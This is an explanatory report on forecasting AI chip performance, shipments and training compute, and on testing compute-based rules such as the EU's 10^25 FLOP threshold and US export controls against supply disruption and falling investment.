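# Forecasting AI Chip Progress and Testing Compute Rules Against Supply Disruption

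## What is being forecast, and why compute rules depend on it

A forecast of AI chip progress estimates how fast the processors that train and run AI models will improve, and how much computing power manufacturers will sell. These forecasts matter to law because governments have begun to regulate AI through computing power, or "compute". The European Union attaches duties to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and the United States restricts who may buy or rent advanced chips. Researchers have proposed going further, with limits that chip makers would build into the hardware and caps on the computing power a developer may use. All of these measures depend on assumptions about future chips. If an earthquake stops a factory or investors lose interest in data centers, those assumptions can fail, and a rule may then cover the wrong models or none.

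### Chips, operations and rates

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a network. Training means running data through the network and adjusting the parameters so that its outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to running totals. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these steps at once.

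One such multiplication or addition, on numbers in the format called floating point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measthe amount of computation done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that rate for a week comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and running for a second week doubles that total without changing the rate.

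The peak rate also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the rate, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service that shares its title with Heim and Koessler's paper. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. A rate quoted without its number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two.

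An AI chip is an assembly of parts. The processor, or logic die, does the arithmetic, but only on data that has reached it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers build in stacks and place right beside the processor, holds that data and feeds it in. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory on one base. In CoWoS, the version from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the base is a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than conventional packaging can achieve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces these parts for the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). TSMC makes the processors and does the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost. If the processor, memory or packaging is missing, manufacturers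 cannot finish the chip, however plentiful the other two are.

### Five quantities that people confuse

"Chip progress" can refer to any of the following.

| Quantity | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | The peak computing rate of one chip | FLOP/s |
| Performance per dollar | The computing rate that one inflation-adjusted dollar of chip spending buys | FLOP/s per dollar |
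| Shipments | The total computing power of AI chips sold in a period | H100-equivalents per quarter or year |
| Installed stock | The total computing power of AI chips sold earlier and still working | H100-equivalents |
| Training compute | The total number of operations that went into training one model | FLOP |

The H100-equivalent expresses a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak rate of operations, so that different kinds of chips can be added together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from 8-bit rates. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This compares the chips' specifications, and chips can perform better or worse than their specifications in real use.

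The five quantities grow at different rates. A new chip with twice the rate at twice the price doubles performance per chip but leaves performance per dollar unchanged. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts recent growth at 1.49 times a year for performance per dollar, 2.5 times for the computing power sold each quarter, and 5 times for the training compute of leading language models. Over two years, those rates compound to factors of about 2, 6 and 25, so using one quantity's growth rate to forecast another soon produces large errors.

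The installed stock of chips can keep growing even when yearly shipments fall. Suppose shipments have grown 2.5-fold every year for a long time, so that last year's chips make up 60% of everything ever sold. If shipments fall by half next year, the installed stock still grows by 30%, assuming no chips retire. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its count because recent sales are much larger than older ones. That is reasonable while sales grow fast, but it would become less so in a long slump, since old chips would make up more of the total and nobody would be replacing them.

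### From chips to training compute

An identity connects the hardware to the model:

C = N × H × U × L

In the formula C = N × H × U × L, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, U is utilization (the share of that peak the chips actually achieve), and L is the training time in seconds. The European Commission (2025) gives developers this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

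U is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting, for data to arrive from memory or for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, and give two to four months as the usual length of a large training run. Take 10,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 40% utilization and 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

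The EU's legal threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run exceeds it by a factor of about three. At the same utilization over 90 days, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 32,000 to reach 10²⁶.

A second method can check such figures without any information about the chips. For each token (roughly a word or part of one), a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP this way, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilization, the identity gives a training time of about 67 days on those chips, well within the usual range.

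Of the other quantities in the table, performance per chip is H, and performance per dollar multiplied by a developer's spending on chips gives N × H. Shipments add to the installed stock, which limits the total N across all developers. Developers can partly choose U and L. A developer who can get only 5,000 chips can still reach the same 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by training for 180 days, so a chip shortage delays a model of a given size before it prevents one. Erben and colleagues think training runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year, which would limit how far longer training can make up for a shortage.

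Number formats also affect training compute. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which is advice from an industry body, count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer in the example moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, training compute would double to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with no new chips.

A model's training compute is less than the total compute its developer paid for. The Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but excludes failed experiments and safety evaluations. Those activities also use chips, as does serving customers, so a forecast that assigned the whole installed stock to training runs would be far too high.

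### Why regulators chose computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI by measuring, reporting, restricting or allocating computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it, comparing compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs.

Compute is measurable because an inspector can count chips and each type has a known processing speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Compute is also physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that is hard to hide because it draws so much power, and whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Nobody can control access to an algorithm in this way once someone has published it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s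 and failed.

Compute comes from very few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite a share of over 90% for Nvidia in the design of data-center graphics processors, and about 90% for TSMC in contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. This concentration makes compute rules enforceable, because a regulator who wants to know where the chips go has only a handful of firms to ask. But trouble at one firm can also cut output worldwide, so the rules' assumptions about supply are worth testing.

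The weak point in the case is the link between compute and what a model can do, because better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

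Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. One commenter replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Using 10²⁶ FLOP also still takes an industrial project, with something like 32,000 H100s running for three months. But many of the models took considerably less, and chips keep getting faster, so the number of chips a developer needs will shrink.

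Measures that work through compute fall into four groups. Training-compute thresholds place legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, as the EU does at 10²⁵. Export controls require a government license before certain buyers can get advanced chips, the equipment to make them or, more recently, remote access to them. On-chip mechanisms are hardware features that let someone verify or limit a chip's location or use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that some of the most ambitious, such as tamper-proof counters of operations, still need years of research. Caps on compute would limit the computing power that a training run, a developer or a country may use, and so far they exist only as proposals.

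### One rule, two quantities

A forecaster has to know which quantity a rule depends on. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a control on data centers that rent out computing power across borders (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026).

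That unit is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit comes to roughly 760 H100s. If a new chip has four times the rate, the limit falls to about 190 chips. Because the number of chips depends on the performance of each one, anyone judging the rule needs a forecast of that performance.

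The American limit does not depend on training compute. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s stays under it. At 40% utilization, those chips can do 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. The company would pass the EU's threshold in a little under 13 months, with no change in its position under the American rule. The EU's threshold is based on the total number of operations, regardless of how many chips performed them or where the chips were located.

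### The order of work

To test a rule against possible futures for chips, a forecaster first measures the trend in the quantity the rule depends on and estimates the error in that measurement. The trend depends on conditions that may change, so the forecaster next checks whether buyers will keep wanting chips, whether someone will finance them, and whether factories can get the parts. Past supply shocks help show how those conditions can fail. The forecaster then uses all of this to build scenarios. This report uses four illustrative paths of shipments for 2027 to 2029: steady growth, a long shortage, a fall in investment, and a sudden loss of output.

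Most rules do not measure shipments, so the forecaster has to convert each path into training compute, using the installed stock and the identity. The stress test then checks whether the rule still works in a scenario where one of its assumptions is false. If it does not, the forecaster can name signposts, which are measurable events or levels that show the assumption is failing, so that a regulator has some chance of acting before the rule stops working.

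## Measuring the trend in chip performance and its error

Published growth rates for AI chips range from about 30% to 138% a year, mostly because people measured different things. A forecaster should therefore choose what to measure before fitting a trend.

### Choosing a measure

Which measure of chip performance to forecast depends on the rule being tested. The American limit on rented computing power calls for a forecast of performance per chip. For a training-compute threshold, performance per dollar is more useful, because developers' budgets limit who can cross the threshold and be covered by the rule.

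The measured trend also depends on the number format. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in eight years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim to a comparison of five Nvidia chips, from 19 trillion FLOP/s in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024, or 138% growth a year. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the 2024 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about four. The 2024 figure also includes a doubling that the chip achieves only when half the numbers in the data are zeros. Without these two effects, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

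A trend in chip performance can count every chip model equally or weight each by its sales. Counting models equally is easy because specifications are public, but it gives a chip that hardly anyone bought as much influence as the H100. Weighting by sales requires estimates of how many chips each company sold and at what price, because companies mostly don't publish those figures.

### What the average dollar bought

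Epoch AI uses sales weights. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ(Pᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ × nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter, cᵢ is the price of one in constant 2025 dollars, and Pᵢ is its total processing performance, the unit used in the American rule. Each type's weight is its share of the quarter's spending.

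The series covers 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly figures, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate, and finds that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the growth rate, calculated by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data, is 36% to 66%. Without the correction for inflation, the rate is 45%.

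The growth rate varied a lot, though. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Chips sold in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar on average than those sold in 2023, and chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more than those sold in 2024.

Because growth was so uneven, the estimated rate depends on the method of fitting. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. That is a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because it also depends on the quarters in between, when performance per dollar stayed low for a year and a half and then climbed steeply. Over three years, 40% compounds to a factor of 2.7 and 49% to a factor of 3.3.

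The average also depends on who is buying. Nvidia designed its H20 chip mainly to comply with American export limits, and the chip delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. In the last quarter of 2024, the H20 accounted for a tenth of all spending in the series, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by about 9%. Export controls had therefore already altered the trend that a forecaster might use to judge them.

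A shift in spending toward Google and Amazon chips has the opposite effect, raising the average even if no chip improves. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but prices Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. A dollar spent on the GB300, the newest Nvidia chip in the series, bought 2.3 times as much as one spent on the H100.

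The GB300 strongly affects the trend because it took more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. In the series, it gives about a third more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. Yet in Epoch AI's sales data of January 2026, the closely related B300 and B200 have the same 8-bit rate, and the B300 costs more. The GB300's gain in the series seems to come from 4-bit arithmetic. A shorter number format normally leaves total processing performance unchanged, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300's 4-bit rate is about 3.1 times its 8-bit rate. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers does not benefit from the faster 4-bit rate. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit rate would lower the last quarter's average by about a fifth and cut growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to about 30% a year.

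### A longer record from one company

Three years is a short record, but Del Sozzo and colleagues study 102 data-center chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They count each model once, but restrict the list to the company and product class that dominate AI work. Peak 16-bit performance rose 62% a year and launch prices rose 15%, so performance per dollar rose 41% (1.62 / 1.15 ≈ 1.41). For the best chip of each year, performance rose 69% a year and prices rose 23%, so performance per dollar rose slightly less than it did across all the chips.

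The 41% is based on prices in current dollars, so correcting for inflation would add a few percentage points. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of them out of the per-dollar analysis. Chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the trend uses their 32-bit rates and therefore includes one change of number format.

| Source | What it measures | Growth per year |
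|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | Peak rate at the lowest precision, five Nvidia chips, 2016–2024 | 138% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit rate per chip, 102 Nvidia chips, 2007–2025 | 62% |
| Epoch AI's earlier studies | 16-bit rate per chip, about 170 devices from many makers | 36% |
| Epoch AI | Performance per dollar, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit rate per dollar, Nvidia chips, 2007–2025 | 41% |
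| Epoch AI's earlier studies | 16-bit rate per dollar, about 170 devices | 30% |

Older estimates of performance per dollar are near the bottom of this range. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or 32% a year, based on research from 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Epoch AI's earlier figures were low because those studies gave weight to seldom-used devices. The earlier studies also fitted separate trends for ordinary circuits and for the specialized matrix circuits that replaced them in AI work, so they left out the gain from switching. For leading AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a growth in performance per chip of 60% a year, close to the 62% for Nvidia's whole range.

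The longer record deserves more trust for choosing between 41% and 49% as the average, because it covers many product generations. Epoch AI's series covers one complete changeover between generations and ends just after it, but it is the better record of what buyers recently got for their money.

### Where the gains came from

Whether a trend continues depends on whether its causes can repeat. In Epoch AI's January sales data, Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the 8-bit rate of the H100. It also has two processor dies instead of one, draws 1,200 watts instead of 700, and costs about $37,000 instead of $25,000. Its rate is therefore only 1.3 times as high per die and 1.5 times as high per watt. Most of the gain in performance per chip came from putting twice as much silicon in the package.

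Nvidia had little choice but to add a second die, because its dies were already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print through one mask. Manufacturers can join more dies, so performance per chip can still grow this way, but each die adds cost and needs its own power and memory. Joining dies therefore raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar, though it saves some money because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

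Chips have traditionally improved through smaller transistors. These fit more circuits in the same area, and for decades each generation also ran faster and used less energy per operation. Manufacturers can still make transistors smaller, but the factories and research get more expensive each time. Progress has slowed in ordinary processors, which depend more heavily on smaller transistors.

Some of the biggest gains came from redesigning the chip for AI. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and specialized matrix circuits (Tensor Cores) in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Designers can keep improving these circuits, but the gain from introducing them happens only once. Nvidia has also freed space on the chip by removing circuits for the 64-bit numbers that scientists use, but the B300 has few left to remove.

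Shorter number formats are close to running out too. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and to 1, and each step reduces accuracy.

Chip performance has also risen because chips use more power. The power rating of each year's best Nvidia chip grew 8.6% annually from 2007 to 2025. This growth can continue as long as operators can cool the chips and supply the electricity, but a data center with a fixed power supply can run fewer chips as each one uses more power.

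Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In the Nvidia record, the speed at which memory delivers data rose 23% a year, compared with 62% for 16-bit performance. If this continues, utilization will fall as peak rates rise, and a forecast based on peak rates alone would overstate training compute. Memory shortages could widen the gap.

Not all recent evidence points that way. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects its chip research, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate of agent capacity uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Peak rates therefore understated progress in running agents. However, the estimate doesn't cover training runs, and one year is too short to overturn an 18-year trend.

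The seller's margin can also change what a dollar buys. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, that drop gave buyers 25% more performance per constant dollar from the same chip. A seller can cut a given margin only once, and can raise it again in a shortage.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because much of it came from short-term steps such as lower precision and multiple dies. Nvidia does promise very large gains from its next generations, but product roadmaps give release dates and peak rates, often at the lowest precision, and leave out prices and how many chips customers will get. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, yet Epoch AI found no revenue from it in Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026. A forecaster cannot include Rubin in a dollar-weighted series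 until there are sales and prices. Until then, 41% a year looks more like an optimistic central assumption than a cautious one.

### The choice of period

Estimates of growth in chip shipments depend heavily on the starting date. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that the computing power sold was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it put annual growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold, which is below the January interval even though both estimates used the same kind of data.

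Most of the difference comes from 2023, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5). The January figure was a fair average of the boom and the slower growth after it, but a poor predictor of growth in the next year. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of 36, and 2.5-fold growth to a factor of 16.

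The January interval could not show this because it covered only the scatter of the quarterly figures around a line, and assumed that one line fitted the whole period. The choice of period adds further error, and the simplest way to show it is to fit several periods and report all the results. Where possible, a period should also cover whole product generations. A performance-per-dollar trend fitted to data ending in mid-2024 would be 6% a year, and one fitted to data starting then would be about 100%.

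Forecasters who drop old data need a reason other than the estimate it gives them. For shipments, the reason is that the 2023 surge started from very low sales and cannot recur from today's level. The case for cutting the growth rate further is weaker. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed again since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

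The computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's price series, growth in 2024 came mostly from spending, which tripled in real terms while performance per dollar rose 23%. In 2025 performance per dollar contributed more, rising 91% while spending rose about 63%. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 68% a year for the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold annually.

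### Progress with time or with output

A trend line assumes that progress depends on time, as Moore's law does. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Wright's law, from a 1936 study by Theodore Wright, ties progress to experience instead. Each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything ever produced, cuts the cost by a constant percentage. For performance per dollar, it takes this form:

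performance per dollar = a × Q^b

Here Q is cumulative output, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly experience pays off.

The two laws give the same forecast while output grows at a steady rate. Suppose performance per dollar grows 49% a year and shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently. After a long run of such growth, cumulative output also grows 2.5-fold a year. Wright's law then matches the trend if 2.5^b = 1.49, so b is about 0.435 and each doubling of cumulative output raises performance per dollar by 35%.

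If shipments fall by half and stay there for three years, each year adds 30% of the starting total, as in the earlier example of falling shipments, so cumulative output grows by a factor of 1.9. Performance per dollar then improves by a factor of 1.9^0.435, or about 1.3, under Wright's law, and by a factor of 3.3 under Moore's law, which depends only on time.

Past data give little help in choosing between Wright's law and Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both and found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate, and that the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. When output grows steadily, the two laws should forecast about equally well whichever is true.

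For AI chips, the length of a slump probably matters most. Designers start work on a chip years before it goes on sale, so the next generation would probably arrive on time after a single bad year, as Moore's law implies. In a longer slump, manufacturers would learn less from production and have less revenue for research, so progress should slow, as Wright's law implies. A forecaster can apply both laws to any scenario in which output falls and treat the gap between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

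### How wrong a forecast could be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. If x is the natural logarithm of performance per dollar, then each year

x(this year) = x(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². (Farmer and Lafond apply the model to costs, which reverses the sign.) Unlike a fitted trend line, a random walk never returns to an earlier path. If a design flaw leaves this year's chips 20% worse than expected, the forecast for every later year drops by 20% as well.

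To forecast T years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes as an estimate of μ, multiply it by T and add the result to the current value. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Each future year brings a shock, and T independent shocks have a combined variance of σ²T. The estimated drift is also off, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake in every year, which contributes σ²T²/m. Together:

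forecast-error variance = σ²(T + T²/m)

A longer record reduces the second term but not the first, which would remain even if we knew the true drift.

Epoch AI's series has two yearly gains, 23% and 91%. Their logarithms are 0.207 and 0.647, with a mean of 0.427 and a standard deviation of 0.311. Over three years, the central forecast is growth by a factor of e^(3 × 0.427) = 3.6. With T = 3 and m = 2, the bracketed term is 3 + 9/2 = 7.5, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.311 × √7.5 = 0.85. This is a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the one-standard-deviation range is growth by a factor of about 1.5 to 8.4.

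Two changes are far too few to estimate σ well, and the range is less reliable than it looks because the calculation treats σ as known, even though it is estimated from a single difference between two numbers. Farmer and Lafond show that when σ is an estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is meaningful only if m is greater than 3. The error also follows Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With two changes, the range of 1.5 to 8.4 has about a 50% chance of containing the result, compared with 68% under a normal distribution. A 90% range would run from one-sixtieth of today's performance per dollar to nearly 800 times it.

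Splitting the same three years into quarters gives 11 changes and a much tighter range, but most of that precision is false because the formula assumes that each change is independent of the one before. The quarterly figures show six small changes, then four gains of 16% to 25% in a row, then another small one. This pattern reflects a single changeover between chip generations, and splitting it into quarters doesn't add data from any other changeover.

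The best way to reduce the error is to use a longer record. Del Sozzo and colleagues report growth of 41% a year over 18 years of Nvidia data, but they do not give the yearly volatility. It can be estimated roughly from other technologies. Across 53 of them, Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress was also more erratic, with volatility (σ) close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. Growth of 41% a year is a drift of 0.34, the natural logarithm of 1.41, which gives a σ of about 0.28. Their data also include long cost records for transistors and for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

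| Record | Past changes (m) | Gain per year | σ (yearly) | Three-year forecast | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, yearly | 2 | 53% | 0.31 | 3.6× | 1.5× to 8.4× |
| AI chips, quarterly | 11 | 40% | 0.19 | 2.8× | 1.7× to 4.5× |
| Nvidia data-center chips | 18 | 41% | 0.28 | 2.8× | 1.7× to 4.7× |
| DRAM | 36 | 57% | 0.38 | 3.9× | 1.9× to 7.7× |
| Transistors | 37 | 65% | 0.24 | 4.5× | 2.9× to 6.9× |

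Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to correlation between yearly changes, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. With their correction for this, the Nvidia forecast has a central gain of 2.8 times in three years and a wider range, from 1.4 to 5.4 times. This is the most defensible of these forecasts for AI chips, though its σ is borrowed and its 18 changes come from a fitted trend.

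### Shocks that are not in the record

The formula estimates σ from past fluctuations, so it accounts only for the kinds of disruption in the record. Suppose a shortage doubled the price of AI chips within a year, halving what a dollar buys. With σ at 0.28, that is a shock of 2.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would predict about once in 150 years. No price record for AI chips is long enough to check that estimate. Epoch AI's series covers three years, and spending on these chips grew in every quarter of that period.

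Pooling many technologies helps a little, because Farmer and Lafond's data contain several long trends that broke, and their results include the errors from those breaks. But they began with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost rose about 14% a year in their data. The test therefore measures how well one can forecast technologies that kept improving, and nobody knows whether AI chips will.

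A forecast of performance per dollar can also be right even if the chip supply fails. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories for a year, shipments would collapse, but the specifications of Nvidia's chips would stay the same, and the few that reached buyers might even sell at the old contract price. Performance per dollar would therefore barely change. Widening the forecast's error band would not capture the lost supply, because the band covers performance per dollar and not the number of chips shipped. The forecaster has to treat such a loss as a separate scenario and estimate how likely it is and how much output it would remove.

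## Checking whether demand and capital can sustain the trend

If performance per dollar rises 41% a year, as in the long Nvidia record, spending on chips has to rise 77% a year after inflation for the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year (2.5 / 1.41 ≈ 1.77). Sustaining the 41% also costs more each year, because each further gain takes more research and a more expensive factory. Extending the trend therefore means predicting that the money will be available, which a forecaster can check separately.

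### The rising cost of better chips

Moore's law has held for decades because companies kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

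The factor depends on which spending counts. It is 8 if one counts only the share of each company's research spending that matches its share of semiconductor patents, and 26 under a broader definition. The direction is the same under every definition tried.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* contains an objection to this reading. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling was a far bigger step than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. That may be right, but the industry would still have to find the extra researchers for the doublings to continue.

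A simple model shows what happens if they don't come:

growth rate = α × S / A^β

Here S is research effort, A is chip density, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as chips improve. For density to keep growing at a constant rate, S has to rise as fast as A^β. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, effort grows about 7% a year and density 35% (doubling every two years), so β is about 0.2. If research effort stopped growing for three years, the doubling time would lengthen only from 2 years to about 2.4. If companies cut research by half, it would lengthen to 4 years once the effect reached products. This assumes that half as many researchers make half as much progress. If their work overlaps, a cut does less harm.

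Factories have become more expensive too. A leading-edge chip factory cost $1 billion to $2 billion in the late 1990s and costs around $20 billion now. About two dozen companies ran such factories in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, abandoned its next process in 2018 because it did not expect to earn back the investment.

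Most of that cost stays the same however busy the factory is. Suppose a $20 billion factory can process 30,000 silicon wafers a month, and its owner writes off the cost over five years. At full output, each wafer carries about $11,000 of the cost. If orders fall by 40%, each carries about $18,500. The manufacturer must then charge more or accept less profit, which leaves less money to help pay for the next factory.

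### How sales pay for research

Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a loop between sales and research. Early computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the military, could justify buying one. Chip makers invested in research, which made chips better and cheaper, so more industries bought them. The extra sales paid for the next round of research.

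The same loop applies to AI chips, with one more step. Better chips let developers train and run better models, which attract paying customers. Developers then use the revenue to buy or rent more chips.

The loop can also run backward. If sales fall, chip makers have less to spend on research, so the next generation arrives late or improves less. Buyers then have less reason to replace the chips they own, and sales fall again. Thompson and Spanuth think something similar has begun to happen to ordinary processors, as users such as AI developers move their spending to specialized chips.

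AI chips gained from that switch, but leading-edge manufacturing now depends on them. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025. A fall in AI spending would therefore reduce the money for new manufacturing processes as well as new AI chips.

### Who is paying in late 2026

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that these four companies made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in the whole year and more in 2027. These figures include buildings as well as chips. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of the quarter's spending on technical infrastructure.

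Until recently, the companies could pay for this out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. Epoch AI found that, for these four companies plus Oracle, capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capital spending would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

That was close to what happened. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the four companies over the latest 12 months, down 70% in a year. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI's trend lines had it turning negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, so both were early. However, a European fine and a bill for inventory added to Alphabet's outflow.

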